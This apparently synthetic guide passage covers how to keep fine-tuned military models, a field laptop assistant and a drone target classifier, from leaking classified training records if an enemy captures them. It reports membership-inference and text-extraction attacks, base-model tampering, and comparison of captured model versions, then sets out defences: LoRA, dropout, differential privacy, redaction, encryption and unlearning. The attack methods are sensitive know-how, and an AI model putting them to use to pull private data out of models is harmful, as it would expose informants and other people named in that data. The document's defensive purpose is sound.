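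The extra stage may also reduce leakage in a way that does not depend on secrecy, because a model that has already learned the style of military reports may need fewer passes over the sensitive ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, better-prepared models leaked more after the same number of passes but less at the same level of performance. The developer therefore has to stop training as soon as the model is good enough, or the extra stage could increase leakage.

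The plan can fail in three ways:

- The laptop assistant stores its base and its LoRA file separately. If the stored base is the intermediate model, the captor has it. The developer would have to merge the two and ship only the result.
- A thief could take the intermediate model from the supplier's server. Every model built on it would then be easier to test.
- The final model can leak the data from the intermediate stage. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) demonstrates membership inference on pretraining data through the fine-tuned model alone, so the intermediate stage should contain nothing sensitive.

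The developer can measure the benefit of keeping the intermediate model secret by running the same membership test twice, once with the public base as the reference and once with the intermediate model. If the detection rates are close, secrecy adds little protection.

### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

For language models, LoRA reduces leakage more than any other single setting a developer can change. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on XSum news text, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and tested them with EZ-MIA. The table gives the share of fine-tuning examples detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

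| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 55 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 13 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 6 |

The ratio shrinks because detection under full fine-tuning is already close to 100%, while detection under LoRA keeps rising with model size. The gap is about 81 percentage points for both the smallest and the largest model.

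One likely reason for the rise is that the same LoRA rank trains more parameters in a larger model. Llama-2 has 32 layers to GPT-2's 12, and its matrices are wider. At rank 16, LoRA on one square matrix per layer trains about 295,000 parameters in GPT-2 and 4.2 million in Llama-2. Ran and colleagues kept the number of trained parameters roughly constant by lowering the rank for larger models. Leakage then rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and fell beyond that. They used different tests and data, so this result supports the explanation but does not prove it.

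Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods and did not report how well the models performed, so some of the LoRA models may have leaked less because they had learned less. Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 include performance, measured by perplexity (lower is better). In their test, the base model was genuine, training lasted 20 passes, and the attacker had a reference model trained on similar text.

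| Dataset | Perplexity, full → LoRA | Detection at 1% false positives, full → LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 18.5 → 20.1 | 14.2% → 3.1% |
| PubMed | 17.4 → 19.2 | 90.2% → 26.6% |
| Penn Treebank (financial news) | 27.7 → 32.0 | 66.5% → 36.7% |

LoRA leaked less on all three datasets, but its perplexity was 9% to 16% higher. *SOFT* removes this difference by training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to the same performance with both methods. LoRA needed more passes and careful tuning to reach that performance, but still leaked less. So LoRA probably does protect the data, though by less than the 55-fold ratio suggests.

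The developer also has to choose the rank. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) found that higher ranks increased memorisation of medical records, though the increases were smaller among the highest ranks. A developer can start with a low rank and raise it only until the model performs well enough.

There is less reason to expect this benefit for the drone classifier, because the fine-tuning method made little difference in the image experiments by Bai and colleagues.

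### Dropout, weight decay and the choice of layers

Ran and colleagues also tested ways to reduce leakage in LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2, including dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so the model depends less on any particular combination of them.

The third method is to leave LoRA off some layers. Each block of Llama-2 has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part widens the data with two matrices, "up" and "gate", and narrows it with a third, "down". Ran and colleagues found that training the up and gate matrices contributed most to leakage. When they excluded both, they raised the rank elsewhere to keep the number of trained parameters about the same.

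The table gives the highest AUC from any of their tests, followed where available by the loss on new text in brackets.

| Training | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout (their default) | 0.765 (1.098) | 0.721 (1.041) | 0.775 (0.950) |
| 85% dropout | 0.686 (1.096) | 0.663 (1.042) | 0.736 (0.955) |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 (1.098) | 0.611 (1.043) | 0.691 (0.959) |
| 99% dropout | 0.553 (1.108) | 0.543 (1.050) | 0.602 (0.970) |
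| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.766 (1.098) | 0.721 (1.043) | 0.777 (0.953) |
| No LoRA on the up and gate matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |

Weight decay made no useful difference. Dropout of 95%, far above the 5% that many developers use, cut the AUC substantially and barely changed the loss. Excluding the up and gate matrices worked about as well. It had little effect on performance for AG News and OAsst, but Ran and colleagues report a moderate drop for the medical questions, possibly because those matrices matter more for learning new knowledge. That could be a problem for an assistant that has to learn facts from patrol reports.

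Savine also found that, within the attention part, the value and output matrices contributed more to memorisation than the query and key matrices. All of these findings may depend on the model's design. Because gpt-oss-20b divides its feed-forward part among many separate "experts", its developer would have to test each choice again.

These results are promising because the changes are easy to make, but Ran and colleagues report only AUC and did not use EZ-MIA. A developer should measure detection at a 1% false-positive rate before relying on 95% dropout, or on dropout combined with excluded layers, which the study did not test.

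Compressing the finished model is a poor substitute. When Wen and colleagues rounded a fully fine-tuned model's weights to four bits, detection at 1% fell only from 4.9% to 4.5%. The AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.785, but the loss on new text rose from 3.19 to 3.58, a 48% increase in perplexity. Better rounding methods would degrade the model less, but they might also reduce detection less.

### Fewer passes and fewer duplicates

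Fewer passes mean less memorisation, but the earlier GPT-2-XL results showed that a single pass can let a membership test detect more than half of the training records. In Ran and colleagues' ten-pass runs, the loss on new text fell at first and then rose, while leakage kept growing. Any pass after the low point therefore makes the model perform worse and leak more. The best stopping point is often earlier, at the first pass where the model does its job well enough. The developers of the laptop assistant and the drone classifier should be able to show why their models need five and thirty passes respectively.

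Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data so that the model does not see it more often than intended. Liu and colleagues removed repeated runs of text from financial news. Stricter removal made the original records harder to detect, but it also raised perplexity and made the shortened records easier to detect when the attacker could guess what they looked like. The likely reasons are that the dataset was smaller and the remaining text was more unusual.

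For patrol reports, deduplication would mostly remove the form's standard wording, along with forwarded and copied messages. It would not remove repeated facts, such as the name of a checkpoint that forty reports mention in different sentences. To reduce that repetition, the developer has to count the sensitive names and drop some of the reports or replace the name in most of them.

For the drone classifier, the equivalent step is to keep one frame from each run of nearly identical video frames. This reduces repetition but can leave even fewer images of a rare vehicle, and that vehicle's class was probably already among the most exposed.

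### Remove sensitive fields before training

A fine-tuned model cannot memorise an informant's name that is not in its training data. Removing names, exact times and grid references from the training data is the most dependable way to protect them, and it works against every kind of test. The developer of the laptop assistant could replace each informant's name with "a local source" and round departure times to the nearest hour.

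Removing details from the training data means the assistant can no longer answer questions about them. Whether it should look them up in a separate store instead is part of the fielding decision. Removal can also be incomplete. A search program may miss a misspelled name or a nickname, and a report about "the pharmacist by the north bridge" identifies someone without naming them. Replacing each name with a fixed code, such as "Source 17", is better for training because the model can connect reports about the same person, but someone who captures the model could make the same connections.

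A redacted copy of the data can also help an enemy if the model trains on the original. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Enron emails. Their attacker used a copy of the victim's training data, with the phone numbers and email addresses masked, to tamper with the base model. After fine-tuning on the unmasked emails under very strict differential privacy, the model revealed three of the email addresses, while a model fine-tuned from a clean base revealed none. If a supplier shares redacted patrol reports with a contractor, the safest course is to train on the redacted version too.

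For images, the developer can remove coordinates and times printed on the frames, and crop each frame to the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. Cropping would remove much of what could reveal a hidden camera's position, but it could also make the classifier less accurate, because the background helps it find vehicles in a full frame.

### How differentially private training works

The changes to the training settings reduce the leakage that known tests can measure. Differential privacy also limits what an unknown test could find. The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which changes each training step as follows:

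1. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately.
2. Shorten any gradient whose length is greater than a fixed limit C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise to every entry of the total.
4. Divide by the number of records in the batch and update the weights.

The second step is called clipping:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If C is 1 and a record's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). A report full of unusual names would normally produce a large gradient and change the weights more than a routine one. Clipping puts the same limit on both. The noise, whose size is proportional to C, then makes it hard to tell whether any particular report contributed to the total.

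The noise in the total does not grow with the batch, so a larger batch reduces the noise relative to what the model is learning. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of fine-tuning generally needs a large dataset and very large batches. That is difficult with 12,000 patrol reports, because five passes in batches of 2,000 would give the model only thirty training steps.

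### What the guarantee allows

Two numbers describe the guarantee. The main one is ε (epsilon), called the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The other, δ (delta), is a small allowance for failure. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record. Training is random, so each dataset can lead to many different models. For any set S of possible models, the guarantee is

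P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Now let S be all the models for which the captor's test would flag the extra record as a member. The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, because the record was in the data. The probability on the right is its false-positive rate, because the record was not. This gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

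The table gives the highest detection rate that this formula allows, ignoring δ.

| ε | Limit at 1% false positives | Limit at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 2,981%) | No limit (298%) |

With ε = 1, a captor who tests 10,000 documents, 100 of them members, could expect to flag at most about three members along with 99 non-members. With ε = 8, the formula gives no useful limit unless the false-positive rate is below about 0.03%. A developer should therefore ask for ε before accepting a supplier's statement that a model is "differentially private".

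The value of δ should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Liu and colleagues use n^−1.1, which would be about 0.003% for the laptop assistant, too small to affect the table much.

The guarantee holds whatever the captor knows, including the public base model and the rest of the training data. Real attacks usually cause much less leakage than the theoretical limit, so some developers accept a large ε. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe if someone has tampered with the base model. They altered a model so that one chosen record would have the greatest possible effect on certain weights, and the measured leakage came close to the limit. They conclude that an ε above 8 is unsafe unless the developer trusts the source of the base model.

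Privacy budgets also add up across model versions. If the enemy captures this year's assistant and next year's, and both were trained on the same report, each with ε = 2, the combined guarantee for that report weakens to ε = 4. The developer should keep a running total for each dataset that includes every model version that leaves its control.

### Protect a whole source or mission

The standard guarantee covers one record, but a military secret is often spread over several. If an informant appears in five patrol reports and the developer trains with ε = 1 for each report, adding or removing the informant changes five records, so the guarantee for the informant is ε = 5. The limit on detection at 1% false positives is then above 100%, so it has no effect. For a checkpoint that appears in forty reports, ε = 40.

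The developer can instead define the protected unit as everything from one source or one mission. During training, they add up the gradients from all of a mission's reports and clip the total, so the whole mission has no more influence than a single report had before. For the drone classifier, the natural unit is a flight.

This makes the noise a much greater problem. Suppose the 12,000 reports came from 400 missions of 30 reports each. The clipped gradients from a full pass could add up to at most 12,000 times C with single reports as the unit, but only 400 times C with missions as the unit. The same noise could therefore be up to thirty times as large relative to what the model is learning. A developer with few missions may be unable to train a useful model at a small ε.

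Some reports belong to more than one unit. If a report quotes two informants, for example, the developer has to decide which informant it counts against or remove one of them from the text. Even then, the guarantee doesn't hide what many units have in common, so a model trained on missions around the same bridge can still reveal an interest in the bridge.

### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

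Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 using LoRA with three privacy budgets, each protecting individual records. The table gives the increase in perplexity over ordinary LoRA (calculated from their losses), followed by the highest AUC from any of their tests.

| ε | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% (0.539) | 4% (0.525) | 15% (0.527) |
| 1 | 17% (0.527) | 5% (0.520) | 20% (0.515) |
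| 0.1 | 139% (0.531) | 24% (0.510) | 69% (0.516) |

Every AUC was close to the level of random guessing, even at ε = 10, where the mathematical guarantee is very weak. Training took between 7 and 31 times as long. Ran and colleagues conclude that the overhead makes the method impractical, but a military developer might accept a 15% rise in perplexity to protect informants. To decide, the developer also needs to know how often the assistant gives a wrong answer.

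Other results suggest that a large privacy budget is not always so effective. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters fine-tuned at ε = 8, a membership test on German encyclopedia text reached an AUC of 0.77 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning, at similar perplexity. On computer code, the AUCs were 0.60 and 0.83. So there is still reason to prefer LoRA when using differential privacy, and a developer who chooses ε = 8 still needs to test the model for leakage.

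LoRA also loses less accuracy than full fine-tuning when training is private. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026), full fine-tuning had the lowest perplexity in ordinary training, but its advantage narrowed substantially under DP-SGD. A more compact variant of LoRA, which breaks the added matrices into smaller pieces, did better than standard LoRA at every privacy budget tested.

The intermediate stage of training on harmless text may do the most to reduce the performance lost to differential privacy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on financial news with differential privacy at ε = 1. Perplexity was 68.6 when they started from the ordinary public model and 25.9 when they started from a model already trained on similar news, compared with 30.4 in their main experiment without differential privacy. A membership test reached an AUC of only 0.55, even though the attacker had the intermediate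 model.

For the laptop assistant, this would mean training first on unclassified exercise reports in the same format, then on the classified reports with a small ε. The exercise reports would have no privacy guarantee, so they must contain nothing the enemy could use. They would also have to resemble real patrol reports closely, because the similar text that Liu and colleagues used came from the same collection as the private data.

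## Decide what to field and prepare for its loss

The measures above reduce leakage but don't eliminate it, so someone still has to decide which model to field where an enemy could capture it. The developer can field the model as it is, retrain it without some records, move those records to a searchable store, keep the model on protected servers, or build on a base model the enemy doesn't have. The right choice can differ between groups of records in the same training set.

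### Set limits before testing

Some records, such as those that could get an informant killed if exposed, should stay out of fielded weights even if tests find no leakage. A membership test can miss a memorised report, and a developer might need to generate thousands of passages to find a name that appears once.

For less dangerous records, the developer can use the test results to decide whether to field the model, provided that it wrote down the acceptable limits before seeing the results. It helps to work out what share of the documents the enemy flags would actually be in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the enemy worries that 200 of its documents have leaked, and 20 of them were in that data. If the test detects 32% of those 20 at a 1% false-positive rate, it correctly flags about 6.4 of them and wrongly flags 1.8 of the other 180, so 78% of the flags are correct. If retraining cuts detection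 to 4%, the test correctly flags 0.8 documents and wrongly flags the same 1.8, so only 31% are correct.

The age of the records matters too. If convoy times lose their value within two weeks, leaving the last month of reports out of the fine-tuning data makes the rest much less harmful to lose, although a captor could still learn about routines that have not changed.

| Option | What a captor gets | Main cost |
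|---|---|---|
| Field the model as trained | Weights to compare with the public base | The leakage that the tests measured, and any they missed |
| Retrain without some records | The same, but without those records | The model knows less |
| Put the records in a store on the device | Their full text, if the captor can open the store | The store needs its own protection |
| Put the records in a store on a server | Recent answers, and access until headquarters cuts it off | No records without a network |
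| Keep the model on a server | Chat logs, and access until headquarters cuts it off | No assistant without a network |
| Build on a base that the enemy lacks | Weights without an exact reference model | Training costs, or dependence on one vendor |

### Retrain without the most harmful records

Retraining should start from the public base model. NIST calls this exact unlearning, a term that also covers retraining from a copy saved before the records were added. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the trained model's weights to reduce the records' influence. It takes less computation but offers weaker privacy guarantees.

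Before retraining, the developer should search the remaining data for the same facts, since another patrol report may name the same informant. The developer should then rerun the leakage tests on the new model, because records that looked ordinary beside the removed ones may now stand out.

### Move records to a searchable store

With retrieval, software searches documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from a report it never trained on. EdgeRunner's software includes links to the passages with the answer, so the user can check it.

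A captured store can be much worse than captured weights. A captor who opens it reads every report in full, with no false positives or invented details. An informant's name that appears in one report might never appear in text generated from the weights, but a keyword search of the store would find it. The search index needs the same protection as the documents, because it often contains extracts or numerical encodings that reveal part of the text.

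A unit that keeps reports in a store can carry only those for its own sector, delete them when it moves on, and give different users access to different documents. It can do none of this with reports inside the model's weights. A record therefore belongs in a device's store only if the unit needs it there and could accept losing its full text. Other records can stay in a store at headquarters.

### Keep the model on protected servers

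If the model runs elsewhere, someone who captures a terminal doesn't get the weights. The US military already works this way in some places. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models in its classified systems. The department also wants to train copies of such models on classified data in a secure data centre, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

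Data can still leak from a model kept on a server. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if everyone in the department shares one model, its answers could show classified information to staff without the right clearance. A thief who breaks into the server gets the weights and possibly the training data.

The main objection to keeping the model on a remote server is that a unit may lose its connection when it most needs the assistant. FitzGerald and colleagues argue for models on the device because an enemy can destroy the data centre or the network connecting to it. A server in a nearby headquarters is a possible compromise, since it needs only a local link and is harder to capture than a laptop in a vehicle. A drone with no antenna cannot reach any server, so it has to carry its model.

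### Build on a base model that the enemy lacks

Results from Jun and No suggest that withholding the base model can considerably weaken a captor's membership tests. But the captor can often substitute a related public model and can still generate text from the fine-tuned model alone.

A private base model is expensive to train, and licensing one makes the military dependent on its owner. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that vendors can adapt open models with classified data and run them on the Defense Department's own hardware, while developers of closed models are unlikely to give their weights to other contractors. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic, a supplier it had relied on, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. By September 2026 it had moved about 90% of the affected classified work to other vendors, and its technology chief,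 Emil Michael, told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake.

A private base also protects less as more models share it, because a captor with two models fine-tuned from it can compare them with each other.

### Protect the weights on the device

Encryption at rest keeps the weights unreadable while the device is off. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends the standard encryption method AES-256 and certified storage devices.

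The hard part is deciding where to keep the encryption key. If it is in a file on the same disk, anyone who captures the disk also has the key. A security chip can hold the key and release it only when the device starts with unmodified software. But a captor can meet that condition by switching the device on, so the chip should also require something the captor lacks, such as a PIN or the user's smart card.

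LoRA makes this easier because the developer has to protect only the added matrices, not the public base model. At rank 16, a LoRA file for gpt-oss-20b's attention matrices takes up roughly 16 megabytes, small enough to keep on a removable card. A patrol that expects trouble can leave the card behind and use the plain public model. But a captor who gets the unencrypted file has the exact change to the weights, with no rounding error. Storing the matrices separately also conflicts with keeping an intermediate base secret.

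If the file was encrypted from the start, destroying the key can make it unreadable almost instantly. NSA lists this method, called cryptographic erasure, among the ways to clear a working drive before reuse or disposal. Erasure is harder in an ambush, because the user may be dead or may have dropped the laptop, and jamming can block a remote command. A timer that erases the key unless the user renews it avoids both problems, but it will sometimes disable a laptop that nobody has lost.

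Most of these protections fail if the enemy takes the device while it is running. The weights must be unencrypted in memory for the model to run, and the disk key is usually there too. Locking the screen does not remove them. Even after a shutdown, memory chips can keep their contents for a short time, or longer if the chips are cooled. If the user is still logged in, the enemy can also question the assistant and open the store without any technical skill.

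NSA's guidance covers "securing data at rest, in transit, and during processing". Some data-centre processors can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, but an ordinary field laptop probably cannot do this for a whole language model. An easier measure is to have the software return only the few most likely tokens at each step. This withholds the full probabilities that the membership and text-recovery tests use, but it helps only if the captor cannot access the weights directly.

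### What the official texts say about weights

A brief search found no public US rule, from 2026 or earlier, on how to classify weights trained on classified data. The official texts cover the data that goes into a model, its outputs and attacks on it.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks treats training data, weights and the documents in a retrieval store as separate targets. It also explains why losing the weights matters: "As the model weights and architecture become known, attackers can launch more powerful attacks". Some of its examples come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Both are useful for describing a threat, but neither is a classification rule.

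NSA comes closer, advising that in general the output of an AI system "should be classified at the same level as the input data". It is unclear whether "input data" includes the training data. If it means only the prompt, the laptop assistant's answer to an unclassified question would be treated as unclassified, even if it contained an informant's name from a classified report. A developer should use the stricter reading, which counts training data as input.

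In a March 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system, confirmed that existing rules, including Executive Order 13526, apply to classified information on AI systems (ISOO, 2026). If a system connects to an environment without the right accreditation, it is "prohibited for agency personnel to input classified information" there. That would rule out fine-tuning on classified reports in an ordinary commercial cloud. The notice does not cover the weights that training produces.

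The executive order offers two arguments for classifying a model's weights. First, people who restate classified information in a new form must carry over its classification, and weights that can reproduce a secret report look like a new form of it. However, weights trained with strong differential privacy may contain no recoverable report. Second, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items when together they reveal something secret that the separate items do not. This could apply to a model trained on a million unclassified maintenance records, if it revealed which vehicles were out of action.

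US anti-tamper policy requires defence programmes to make it harder for an enemy to reverse-engineer the technology that gives US forces an advantage. A target classifier might count as such technology, but a developer shouldn't assume that a plan to protect the classifier also protects the people named in its training data.

Later in 2026 the Pentagon began to change how it makes classification decisions. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo ordering a trial of an AI-aided Air Force system. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Josh Wallin, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, warned that an enemy could piece together secrets from separately declassified items, and that such a system might speed this up.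 By late November the department was rolling out a new system for managing classified material (Federal News Network, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling*, 2026). The search found nothing in these changes that settles the status of weights.

Until a rule exists, the safest course is to handle the weights at the highest classification of any record used in training. The developer can then request a written decision from the official responsible for that data and attach the leakage results.

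### Two captured versions can be compared with each other

Updates allow a second comparison. An enemy who captures both last year's assistant and this year's can use the older one as the reference model, and the difference between them comes mostly from the newer data.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, measured this with a differential score. For a phrase made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, it adds up the rise in each token's probability:

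DS = Σ [p_new(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − p_old(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

A relative version of the score divides each rise by the old probability. In the convoy example, the probability of "0540" rose from 0.001 to 0.2, so the token adds 0.199 to the plain score and 199 to the relative score.

A captor can search for leaked phrases without having a candidate in mind. A search program scores every possible first token, keeps the best ones, extends each of those with every possible next token, and repeats until the phrases are long enough. Researchers trained one model on Reddit comments and a second on the same comments plus newsgroup messages about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search using both models ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, a phrase that appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the comments. A search using only the second model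 did not find it in the top 10,000.

They also planted an invented five-word phrase in the new data and tried different ways of making the update. The table shows the phrase's differential score, which can't exceed 5. Each update included as much additional public text as the old model had trained on.

| How they made the new version | Phrase planted 5 times | Phrase planted 50 times |
|---|---|---|
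| Retrained from scratch on old and new data | 0.23 | 3.04 |
| Continued from the old version | 0.46 | 3.27 |
| Continued from the old version, then trained on more public text | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Retraining from scratch leaked less than continuing training, but not by much for the phrase planted 50 times. Adding public text to a retrained update made almost no difference to the score. A final stage on public text helped a great deal, as long as the attacker never saw the model from before that stage. It may also make the model forget useful parts of the new data, so the developer would have to retest its performance. Differential privacy also hid the phrase, but at ε = 5 the share of next words the model predicted correctly fell from about 23% to 12%.

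These were small models, so their scores will not apply to gpt-oss-20b. The same comparison is still easy to make, because the newer tests in earlier sections work with any two versions that share a vocabulary. Suppose the laptop assistant's next version is made by training the fielded one on 800 new reports. Comparing the new version with the public base shows the effect of all 12,800 reports, while comparing it with the fielded version shows the effect of only the 800 new ones, and small datasets are usually easier to recognise.

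Deleting records can expose them in the same way. If the developer removes one informant's reports and retrains, an enemy with both versions can search for phrases that the retrained model is less likely to produce. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that a person who asks a company to delete their data could make that data easier to find. Removal works best before the developer fields the first version.

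The developer should repeat the leakage tests before each release, using as the reference each earlier version that an enemy might have. Records added since that version are the members, and a second run should look for deleted records. Fewer, larger updates give a captor fewer pairs of versions to compare. Retraining each version from the public base is also safer than continuing to train the previous one.

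### Decisions for the two invented systems

The laptop assistant's first version fails because the membership test detected 32% of reports at a 1% false-positive rate, and the developer's limit for detection was 5%. Suppose generated text also revealed the officer who signs half the reports, but none of the informants. The developer still removes the informants' names, along with the signatures, and rounds the departure times. The developer also removes the whole report that quotes the enemy's supply plan, because a membership test could recognise the quotation even without names.

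The second version starts from the public base model, with fewer passes over the data, higher dropout and no LoRA on the up and gate matrices. Suppose detection falls to 4% and the assistant still answers well enough. The store shrinks from 300 reports to the 60 that cover the unit's current sector, with informants' names removed, and the originals stay on a server at headquarters. The LoRA file and the key to the store go on the user's smart card, and the software deletes chat logs after each patrol.

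The unit can now field the assistant. If an enemy takes the laptop while it is running, the commander should expect to lose 60 redacted reports, that day's questions and a model that recognises some old patrols. The commander should accept that risk in writing before the first patrol.

The drone classifier can't use a server or a text store, so the developer mainly has to choose which frames to train on. Suppose LiRA detects 9% of frames overall but 60% of those in the rarest class, a new air-defence vehicle with 40 frames. The hidden camera took 25 of those 40. The developer removes every frame from that camera and from the flight over the fuel depot, then crops the rest.

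That leaves 15 frames of the new vehicle, and the retrained classifier misses it too often. Simulated images might make up for the shortage. If they do not, the developer should drop the class from the single-use drones' classifier and keep it in a separate one that stays at headquarters and can search returned footage. The developer also trains the drone classifier for fewer passes and tests the rare classes again before approving it.

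The crew loads the key into the drone's memory just before launch and never writes it to storage. If a crash cuts the power, the key is soon lost. A drone that lands intact with its battery connected would still hold the key, so the software should erase it when the motors stop or the planned flight time runs out. Some drones will fail to erase the key, and the choice of frames has to allow for that.

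### What to do after a loss

A response depends on records that the developer made before the loss. For every version, these should list the exact training records, the version it was trained from, the hash of the weights and the location of each copy. NSA similarly advises organisations to "track the training data used in various model lineages". After a loss, the unit and the developer should take these steps:

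1. Cut off the device's access to every server and send an erase command if one exists. Treat the command as unsuccessful unless the device confirms it.
2. Establish the version, the state of the device when the unit last had it, and whether the smart card or key was with it.
3. If the captor may have been able to open the store, treat all its documents and any chat logs as fully exposed. Warn the people they identify before doing anything else with the list.
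4. If the captor may have readable weights, treat every record used to train that version as possibly exposed, including those that no test detected. Start with the records that could do the most harm, and move the camera or change the route where the inventory calls for it.
5. Assume that the enemy will test its own documents against the model. Sources who supplied such documents may need protection even if no report names them.
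6. Withhold any later version that continues from the lost one, and any from which the developer has deleted sensitive records. Retest each with the lost version as the reference before releasing it. Versions already in the field need the same test, and the unit should recall those that fail.
7. If two models built on the same private base are missing, stop counting the secrecy of that base as protection for any other model.

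If the device was switched off and the key was stored elsewhere, the weights are probably safe for now. But the enemy can keep the encrypted file for years and try again to decrypt it if the key turns up or someone finds a weakness in the encryption. The developer should keep the loss on record for as long as any secret in the training data still matters, which could be decades for an informant's name.
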